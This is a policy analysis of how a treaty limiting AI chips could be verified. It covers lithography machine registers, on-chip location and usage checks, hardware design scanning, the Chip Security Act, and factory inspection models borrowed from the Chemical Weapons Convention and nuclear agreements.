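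The number of entries is therefore a minor burden. Inspections would be a greater one, especially for factories that use the same immersion machines to make car electronics, camera sensors or ordinary memory, because inspectors would have to enter them even though they make no AI chips. It would make sense to inspect closely only the factories with enough other equipment to make 7-nanometre chips, and to ask the rest for an annual declaration and advance notice before they move a machine. If one of these factories later bought advanced etching machines, it would be inspected closely too.

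Servicing could reduce the number of separate inspections, because an engineer who is already working on a machine can record its serial number, location, configuration and exposure count in a few minutes. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute. At that rate, 343 machines would need nearly 700 visits a year.

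Suppliers could also refuse to service a machine. CTS and the American Enterprise Institute recommend this for machines in China that can make advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require it. If each machine is serviced every six months and the visits are evenly spread, half the machines would miss a visit within three months of a cut-off. How quickly output would then fall is uncertain, because owners could stockpile parts, take them from idle machines or train their own engineers.

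Cutting off service completely would also remove the engineers who can see where the machines are and how much they run. Governments would give up their best source of information in return for a gradual loss of production, and owners would have no further reason to keep their machines in place. A conditional rule avoids this problem by having ASML service any registered machine at its declared site and refuse service if the owner hides or moves it. Owners would then have a practical reason to keep their register entries accurate, provided their governments let the engineers report what they saw.

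## Building verification features into chips during manufacture

Counts at the packaging plant and registers of lithography machines give no information about a chip after it leaves the factory. Inspectors can visit a data centre to check whether the chip is still there, but they can't tell what it computes by looking at it. Manufacturers could help by adding hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report or limit its location or use. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would add such features in its third phase.

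The factory is a convenient place to add verification features because few companies make AI chips and an owner can't easily remove a circuit from a finished chip. Chip designers already include some of these features for ordinary cybersecurity. An agreement between rivals would need more secure versions, and each side would need a way to confirm that the other's chips contain them.

### Features and the steps that add them

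Most of the other features depend on each chip having an identity that nobody can copy. The designer reserves a small area of the logic die for a secret number, called a private key, which the manufacturer typically writes there when it tests the chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. A signature is better evidence of a chip's identity than a serial number on a label, but it proves only that the signer has the key. If a thief copies the key from the chip or from the factory's records, a signature no longer identifies the chip.

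With secure boot, a chip checks each time it starts that its system software carries an approved signature. The foundry builds the necessary circuits into the logic die. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat secure boot as the only essential feature for verification inside the chip, because system software can constrain everything else the chip does. Secure boot proves that approved software started, but not that the software is free of flaws. Owners can often switch the feature off, so an agreement would have to remove that option or make its use visible.

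Location reporting combines the chip's identity with a clock. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip returns its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

d = ct ÷ 2

from the server, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner.

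Manufacturers can add location reporting through software, even after selling a chip, if the chip already has a secure key. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the American think tank IAPS, estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses, because an unplugged chip cannot reply. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, in storage or stolen.

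Signed usage records would show what a chip has done. System software would log the code, the data and the resulting model, then sign the log with the chip's key. Baker and colleagues call this record a workload certificate. A developer could use it to prove that a model came from particular code and data. Each chip could also keep a secure count of its certificates, so that inspectors would notice if the owner deleted one. The foundry would supply the circuits for secure boot and storage, and the software could be added later. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The records depend on the software recognising a model, which is difficult if the owner disguises it as other data.

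The packaging plant or server maker could add a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows damage if opened. An intact enclosure is evidence that nobody has altered the chip since it was sealed, but not that the chip was sound beforehand. The enclosure doesn't stop anyone from breaking in, so inspectors would have to examine a random sample. A tamper-proof enclosure would resist a break-in or disable the chip, but Baker and colleagues consider this a major technical challenge.

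### Checking that a chip matches its design

These features are useful only if the other side trusts the chip. If Nvidia's chips sent usage records to Chinese inspectors, Beijing might suspect that a hidden circuit had falsified the records. Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

Baker and colleagues propose that the designer disclose the relevant parts of the design and that inspectors compare them with finished chips. Engineers write a design in a hardware description language. Software converts this into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections, and then into the layout that the foundry prints. Inspectors would strip a finished chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the declared layout. They would then reconstruct the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist.

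Chip companies already use these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. Inspectors could also rerun the design software, but it may not produce the same layout twice, and processing a single design can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Either way, a match shows only that the foundry built what the designer declared. A chip made faithfully from a malicious design would also match, so experts from both sides would have to search the design for backdoors.

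A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide, so a full scan could take too long to be useful. Baker and colleagues suggest assigning each layer to a different copy of the chip and scanning the copies in parallel. Inspectors could also scan only the block that holds the keys and security circuits. This would be easier if the block handled only security, but in leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, a more general processor handles security.

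Scanning destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. As with random registry audits, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the fraction of chips altered and *n* is the number scanned. This assumes that a scan never misses an alteration. With 1 percent altered and 300 scanned, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Random sampling is much less effective when few chips have been altered. If a government altered 1,000 chips out of 10 million, inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 for the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the destroyed chips would cost about $900 million.

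Inspectors could look for hidden circuits by taking one die from every production lot. Adding a hidden circuit requires altered masks, and a factory would normally use the same masks for a whole lot, which yields about 1,000 working H100-sized dies. Sampling would use about 0.1 percent of the working dies, or none if inspectors took defective ones, which have the same layout. Inspectors would still need the mask register and the production log to check that nobody had switched masks partway through a lot. They would also need other methods to detect changes to individual chips after fabrication.

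### Who holds the keys

No scan can reveal whether a chip designer kept copies of the private keys. The designer can also normally sign updates to firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip, so it could replace the agreed software after inspectors had approved it. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's signing key and letting the verifying side approve updates instead. In a treaty between rivals, though, the chip's owner would have to trust the verifier not to install something harmful.

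Under joint custody, a chip would accept new firmware only if both governments had signed it. Neither could change the software alone, but either could hold up an urgent security fix, so they would need a deadline for reviewing updates. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the two sides simulate a compliant start-up together, on hardware that keeps each side's information private. Inspectors could then compare each chip's own start-up report with the simulated result, which both governments would accept as a reference.

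### How secure present chips are

Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, because low-budget researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for secure start-up and confidential computing. The owner of an AI chip also has physical access to it, and a state that wanted to cheat could have a well-funded laboratory attack the chip.

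Flaws in the silicon usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

Some products have become more secure. Hobbyists routinely broke the software restrictions on iPhones in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Apple had a strong commercial reason to improve its security. AI chip designers compete mainly on speed, and security can slow a chip down or delay its release.

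In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that hardware-enabled mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, or until sometime between 2026 and 2029. Engineers have since made the most progress on verifying chips' location. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, using confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program processes it. But in 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that secure boot and tamper-proofing still needed a thoroughly vetted, open-source design, which leading chipmakers would then have to adopt.

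### Factory features and retrofitted devices

Even a perfect factory feature would cover only new chips, so, like factory records, it would leave out the existing stock.

Data centres could instead attach monitoring devices to existing chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power and temperature. Inspectors would compare the readings with the work the owner had declared. If a training run took longer or used more power than the declared work should need, the chips might also be doing undeclared work.

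| | Factory-installed features | Retrofitted devices |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Only where the chip already has suitable circuits | Yes, in some versions |
| View of the computation | Direct, through logs of code and data | Indirect, through traffic, power or heat |
| Who can make the hardware | The chip's designer and foundry | A supplier that both sides have vetted |
| Correcting a flaw | May require a new chip | Replace the device |
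| Chips diverted before installation | Location software might notice their absence | No information |

An attached device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and both governments can examine its design and watch its manufacture. This makes retrofitting the better choice for an early agreement between rivals. It would still take time, because somebody would have to install the devices in every declared data centre. The strongest network taps would also require new hardware around the chips, and analysing the readings would probably require separate computers that both sides trust.

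Location software is an exception because it needs no new device. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips (including the B300) and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper (including the H100) and Ampere chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced this software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional tool in December 2025. It measures the delay between a customer's chips and Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use it and would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, they would provide only around 1 percent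 of the world's computing power. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalise customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exports of advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. It was not law as of 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not settled the wording.

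The committee's version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, a feature of the chip, or an inspection of the buyer's site. Exporters would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they had evidence of tampering. The secretary of commerce could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

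In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which might give a buyer time to hide evidence. Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement. Stronger mechanisms could now take about four years, with two for an assessment and two more before Commerce required them.

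Companies have given mixed accounts of whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s, which supports Foster's account that the basic method is feasible but does not show whether it would resist a determined state.

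CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends supplementing them with a few visits. A visit can establish why a chip has stopped replying.

The act would be of limited use for a treaty. It covers American chips abroad, so it would give China no information about chips in American data centres and Washington none about Huawei's chips. But the committee's text allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman would make this compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty.

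### Backdoors, privacy and remote shutdown

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would make chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. Any added software can contain errors, and a flaw shared by millions of chips would attract attackers. The risk from location checks seems modest, because they rely on an identity function that modern chips already have. Joint control of firmware would be more dangerous, because a stolen signing key could let an attacker install software on many chips at once.

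Foreign buyers may also see the features as a means of American control. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies building. A treaty could give Chinese engineers the right to examine the design and a sample of the chips, which US export rules alone would not give customers.

How much privacy the owner loses depends on what the chip reports. A timed reply reveals the chip's maximum distance from a server but nothing about the owner's work. Usage records are far more sensitive because they concern code, data and models worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues would use confidential computing to let inspectors test a model without seeing it. The owner could approve the testing program in advance and limit its output to a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to workloads that use thousands of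 chips for several months, which would exempt most users but miss the smaller runs that the MIRI draft bans.

Remote shutdown raises a larger political problem. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring one. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would check its licence before connecting.

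Licensing could make stolen chips useless. Baker and colleagues discuss a version in which a chip would slow down unless it regularly received a signed confirmation that its owner was complying. But whoever issued the confirmations could disable another country's data centres during a dispute, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action.

The voting rule for renewing chip licences would matter a great deal. If the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If both had to approve a shutdown, a government that broke the agreement could veto the shutdown of its own chips. A panel of five states, with three votes needed to withhold a licence, would avoid both problems, but the two countries would have to agree on the other three members.

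Baker and colleagues also describe a system in which the inspected state would issue its own licences, without a foreign veto, from a small set of known chips. Inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. They could see whether the state had licensed more chips than it had declared, but they could not switch any chips off. To guard against sabotage, the state could keep spare licensing chips in secure places.

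## Inspecting chip factories: the Chemical Weapons Convention and other models

To count wafers, memory stacks or lithography machines, inspectors must be able to enter privately owned factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) this right in the chemical industry. Like AI chips, many of the chemicals it covers are legal products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, so inspectors have to check that legal producers aren't supplying weapons makers.

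### What chemical companies declare

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with ingredients that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals are also dangerous, but industry uses them in modest amounts. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that make large quantities of other organic chemicals.

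The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires governments to declare every site that made, processed or used more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the last three calendar years, or expects to in the next. The threshold is 1 kilogram for the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kilograms for two other toxic chemicals and one tonne for a longer list of ingredients. Each declaration gives the site's address, its capacity, the amounts it handled and their purpose. Governments report past activity within 90 days after the year ends and planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins. They must report any additional work planned later at least five days before it starts.

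Routine inspections begin at ten times the amounts that trigger a declaration. A site that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore be declared but is not routinely inspected.

### Routine visits

The OPCW chooses sites so that operators can't predict the date of an inspection. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit lasts up to 96 hours. No site receives more than two such visits a year. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, the notice is 120 hours and the visit lasts 24 hours, according to the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*.

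At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors follow the chemical through the plant. They may look at the delivery and storage areas, the pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste. They check the records for signs of diversion and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. After the first inspection, the OPCW and the host government usually sign a facility agreement with detailed procedures for later inspections.

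The OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2, 10 Schedule 3 and 130 other chemical plants. The agency planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

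The OPCW then ran short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), and the agency planned to pause operations in December. The unpaid American dues make up about two-thirds of the shortfall.

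A chip inspectorate funded by dues from the states it inspected would face the same risk. A levy on chips would be more dependable. If chips kept being added at the pace of the year to May 2026, a levy of about €6 per new H100-equivalent would raise as much as the OPCW's entire budget.

### Managed access and confidentiality

The host government can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through managed access, in which it negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see. Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the official copy on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off screens and restrict laboratory tests to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a given number of buildings to enter, rather than entering all of them. If it refuses full access to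 a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that nothing illegal happens there, perhaps by letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

The rules in Part X were written for inspections that follow an accusation, but they also apply to routine visits at plants in the fourth category, according to Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*.

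The Convention's Confidentiality Annex sets the rules for handling the information afterwards. It is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, but the annex exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff leak a secret. Chipmakers would probably demand better terms, such as a compensation fund, because a leaked manufacturing process could help a competitor for years.

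### Challenge inspections

Any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. The team can't include citizens of the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state may propose an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

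The host country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives in the country. At an undeclared site, it then has up to 108 hours to let the team in, so five days can pass between notice and access. At a declared chemical plant, that interval is at most about 39 hours, including 24 for the journey and three for a briefing. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

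Gade, who was the OPCW's chief chemical weapons inspector for nearly a decade, calls challenge inspections the most significant aspect of the Convention (*Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, 2013). Yet no member has ever requested one. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions, but did not use the procedure. The OPCW told its members in March 2026 that it had no authority to act on its own initiative in such a case.

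States have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser must explain its concern and supply the information behind it, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own. An inspection that finds nothing helps the accused, even if it removed the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

Evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive even when the host cooperates. In August 2025 Syrian chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until the base was safe to visit, and the OPCW asked Syria's new authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December, reportedly for destruction at a scrapyard.

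A chip agreement could make some inspections automatic, so that no government would need to accuse another or reveal what its spies knew. If the dies and memory stacks in a plant's accounts did not match, or a lithography machine went offline, the inspectorate would have to visit within a day.

### What a chip factory would declare and show

The table adapts the Convention's rules for Schedule 2 sites to a chip foundry.

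| Element | Chemical plant | Chip foundry |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a declaration | A set weight of a listed chemical | Any wafer with a registered AI design, or machines able to make one |
| Timing | Yearly, and five days before extra work | Monthly, and five days before the first wafer of a new AI design |
| Areas open to inspectors | Storage, pipes, outside of reaction vessels, waste | Stores of blank wafers and masks, outside of machines, scrap, shipping dock |
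| Records | Amounts made, used and shipped | Production log, mask use, exposure counts, working dies per lot |
| Samples | Listed chemicals present or absent | Die matches the registered design or doesn't |
| What stays hidden | Unrelated processes and products | Process recipes, defect maps, other customers' designs |

A process recipe is the list of settings for each manufacturing step, such as the gas mixture, temperature and time for an etch. Foundries spend years adjusting these settings to raise their yield, the share of dies that work. SMIC probably has much lower yields than TSMC, so it could benefit greatly from TSMC's recipes. Inspectors can count wafers without seeing the recipes, just as a chemical inspector can follow materials in and out of a reaction vessel without opening it.

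Yield is harder to hide because inspectors need it to compare a foundry's output with the dies that reach the packager, but a competitor could also use it to judge how well the process performs. The foundry could report only the number of working dies in each lot and withhold the maps showing where defects occur on the wafer. Those maps are more useful for improving a process.

### A visit from notice to report

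A foundry given 48 hours' notice of an inspection could immediately send the inspectorate a sealed copy of its production log, so that staff can't change old entries before the team arrives. Wasil and colleagues describe OPCW visits as a tour followed by a detailed plan, a physical inspection and a review of records. A foundry visit could follow the same order.

On the tour, inspectors compare the lithography machines with the register. Wasil and colleagues point out that the machines at a site show what kinds of chips it can make. Before the inspectors look at the machines, the host covers the control screens because they may display process recipes.

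The inspectors then choose lots from the log and ask to see them. They count the wafers and check which masks the factory used. They must also choose wafer carriers on the factory floor and look for them in the log, because a sample drawn from the log can't include an unlogged lot.

A small sample of wafer carriers would rarely reveal a single lot missing from the production log. TSMC can start at least 6,400 lots a month on its 3-nanometre process, so 50 carriers chosen at random would have less than a 1 percent chance of including a particular lot. Inspectors could do better by comparing the production log with the exposure counts on the lithography machines and the full record from the factory's automated transport system, which tracks every carrier it moves. The foundry controls the production log and the transport record, so the exposure counts would need protection against tampering.

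Inspectors could also speak privately with employees. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking claims about chip production. A production planner who sees wafers with no customer week after week is more likely to notice a diversion than an inspector who visits for four days. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready, which is a good reason to begin with visits while engineers develop better monitoring equipment.

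After a routine chemical inspection, the team gives the host its preliminary findings within 24 hours and a final report within ten days. The report, with any comments from the host, goes to the OPCW's director-general no later than 30 days after the visit. That schedule is fast enough for a foundry, because dies normally need at least another eight weeks before they ship as finished chips, although a secret packaging line might be quicker. Inspectors at a packaging plant would have to report a suspected loss the same day, because a thief with 1,000 finished H100s could break the MIRI draft's training limit before a report on the 30-day schedule reached the director-general.

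### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors could visit chip factories more often than chemical plants because there are far fewer of them. The OPCW has several thousand industrial sites to choose from, so most go years without a visit, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the silicon for AI chips. These factories also cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so an owner can't move production elsewhere when inspectors come.

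With so few sites, inspectors could visit often enough for managed access to work. Suppose a factory's owner hides an undeclared line in one of its 40 production areas and lets inspectors choose ten areas to see on each visit. Each visit has a 25 percent chance of finding the line. Two visits a year, the Convention's limit for Schedule 2 sites, would give a 44 percent chance of finding it within the year, whereas monthly visits would give 97 percent. Wasil and colleagues warn that a violator could conceal manufacturing capacity, so inspectors must be able to choose from every building on the site, including those the owner describes as offices or storage.

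Small quantities are a greater problem with chips than with chemicals. A carrier with 25 wafers weighs less than 10 kilograms and holds about 1,000 working H100-sized dies. During a challenge inspection, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the team enters the country. The minimum notice is 12 hours before the team arrives, so somebody could have 24 hours to remove the wafers unrecorded. Part X also exempts employees and their private cars from searches on the way out, so a carrier could leave in a car boot even after the inspectors arrived. A chip agreement would need exit searches that begin as soon as the host receives notice.

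AI chips also change much faster than the convention's list of chemicals. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* shows changes to that list in only one year, 2020, more than two decades after the treaty took effect. Nvidia releases new AI chips every year or two. A list that governments had to renegotiate for each new chip would always be out of date, so a technical committee would have to classify new designs under agreed criteria. Facility agreements would last longer if they described how inspectors trace a production lot and listed particular products in an annex.

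Inspectors could be a security risk. Most of the people best able to understand a foundry have worked for chipmakers, and many come from the states that compete in the industry. The Convention lets a government reject individual inspectors in advance. If Taiwan rejected everyone from China, and China rejected everyone from Taiwan and the United States, the inspectorate could still recruit in countries such as Singapore and Germany, which have chip factories. It would have to train these recruits, because neither country makes leading AI chips.

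### National law and industry objections

An international right to inspect also has to work under national law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads, hosts and escorts chemical inspections, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. BIS also administers export controls on AI chips. It has relevant expertise, but Chinese inspectors might doubt that an agency restricting their country's chip supply would treat them fairly.

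American lawmakers attached other limits to US participation in the late 1990s. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the Convention has no such exception. Samples can't leave the country for analysis. If a company doesn't consent, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine visit and a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. The criminal warrant requires probable cause, which a foreign accusation based on secret intelligence may not establish.

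These limits would leave large gaps if applied to chips. The president could keep inspectors out of TSMC's Arizona factories or Intel's, and Beijing would probably claim the same right at SMIC. The ban on exporting samples would do less harm, since both sides could examine dies together in an American laboratory. A refusal on security grounds should trigger a fixed penalty, such as a halt to AI chip production at that site, which Article VI of the MIRI draft requires where monitoring is inadequate.

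Company objections can also help to prevent an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and in 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add one. American drug companies feared that foreign inspectors on routine visits would learn about their products and production methods. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger commercial secrets and biological defence work without catching cheats, and the negotiations collapsed. Industry opposition was one of several causes of the failure.

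The chemical industry took a more favourable view of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies advised the negotiators for years and opened plants for trial inspections before governments settled the text. Chipmakers' secrets are as valuable as drug companies', but their factories are large and hard to hide, so inspections would be more likely to catch a violation.

The United States could test how much an inspection would reveal by asking retired process engineers to play foreign inspectors at a chip factory and write down every detail of the manufacturing process they could infer. If they learned little, companies would have less reason to object to inspections. Otherwise, their notes would show which screens and machines to cover.

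### Resident inspectors, cameras and seals

Periodic visits leave a factory unobserved for most of the year, since two four-day visits cover only about 2 percent of it. Nuclear agreements have filled such gaps with inspectors who live beside a factory and with monitoring equipment that stays in place between visits.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to make the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked similar, so up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. They could take measurements and X-ray images and open a few canisters a year, but they did not enter the production halls. Soviet inspectors had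 the same rights at a plant in Utah. This method, called portal monitoring, continued until 2001.

At a foundry, portal inspectors could distinguish most phone wafers from AI wafers by the visible size of the dies. A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of an H100's, or around 640 phone processor dies at a typical 100 mm². A low-resolution camera could measure die size without recording the circuits. Network switches and ordinary server processors also use large dies, so inspectors would need mask records to classify those wafers. A designer could also split an AI chip into many small dies, but a packager would then have to join them, and inspectors at the packaging plant would see the joined dies.

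The small size of wafers is again a disadvantage. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore cars because a missile wouldn't fit in one, but a wafer fits in a bag, so inspectors at a foundry would have to scan every bag and parcel. Posting 30 people at each of 20 foundries would also require a staff of 600, not counting those needed to monitor the packaging and memory plants.

The IAEA uses cameras and seals so it needs fewer people. Wasil and colleagues note that its seals carry unique identifiers and show whether anyone has opened a container. Seals would suit mask stores, idle packaging machines, retired lithography tools and scrap awaiting destruction, because nobody needs to touch these every day. Cameras would suit storeroom doors and shipping docks. Neither would work well on a production line, where a seal would stop work and a camera might record trade secrets.

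| Task | Most suitable model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking machines and production records | Chemical Weapons Convention's routine visits | Short and infrequent under the Convention's rules |
| Investigating a suspected secret factory | Challenge inspections | No state has ever requested one |
| Counting wafers or chips as they leave | Portal monitoring | Requires a large staff and searches of small parcels |
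| Watching masks, idle machines and scrap | IAEA cameras and seals | The host can remove them |

Iran's removal of 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022 shows how serious the last weakness is. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, cameras monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the removal, the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

The same gap at a chip factory would grow quickly. The four largest AI chip designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. At that rate, and with the dies per wafer and yield assumed for the H100, about 1.5 million working dies would go unverified if all the foundries involved were unmonitored for a month. Packaging and memory records could account for most of them if those plants remained open to inspectors. If one government closed its foundries, packaging plants and memory plants at once, inspectors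 would have to treat the factories' maximum possible output as undeclared chips.

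## Chipmakers as monitoring agents

Companies in the supply chain record every order, even between inspections, because they need the records to do business. Export controls already require many of them to screen customers and report sales. An agreement on AI chips could use the same records, although the companies earn money from the sales they would be monitoring.

### What the companies know and must check

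ASML, TSMC, the HBM makers and Nvidia all know what they sold and to whom, and ASML also learns how customers use its machines when it services them. The others know much less about what happens after the first sale. A chip designer can resell the dies TSMC makes for it, and a server maker can sell Nvidia's chips to a dealer Nvidia has never dealt with. But some records do cover later sales. In May 2025, investigators from the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia about its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). They evidently expected Nvidia to know about some chips that Megaspeed had bought from others.

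Suppliers screen customers partly because of the Entity List, a US blacklist. An exporter needs a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed company, and the Commerce Department often refuses to grant one. US rules also cover advanced AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC must follow them in Taiwan. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Memory makers therefore have to know where their HBM is going. ASML needs Dutch export licences for its most advanced machines.

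### Supplying data, certifying and refusing

These duties give companies three different roles, which require different amounts of trust.

| Role | Existing example | What the company decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Monthly reports on some AI chip exports | Nothing, if it reports every sale | It omits or misstates a sale |
| Certifying compliance | Foundries that verify a chip's transistor count | Whether a chip meets the rule | It approves a valuable customer's chip too readily |
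| Refusing supply | Nvidia's "no sell" list | Who can buy | It acts too late or cuts off an innocent buyer |

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For these exempt sales, exporters must file monthly reports listing the parties and their owners, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A treaty's chip register would need nearly the same information. The main omission is serial numbers, which a regulator would need to identify a particular chip later.

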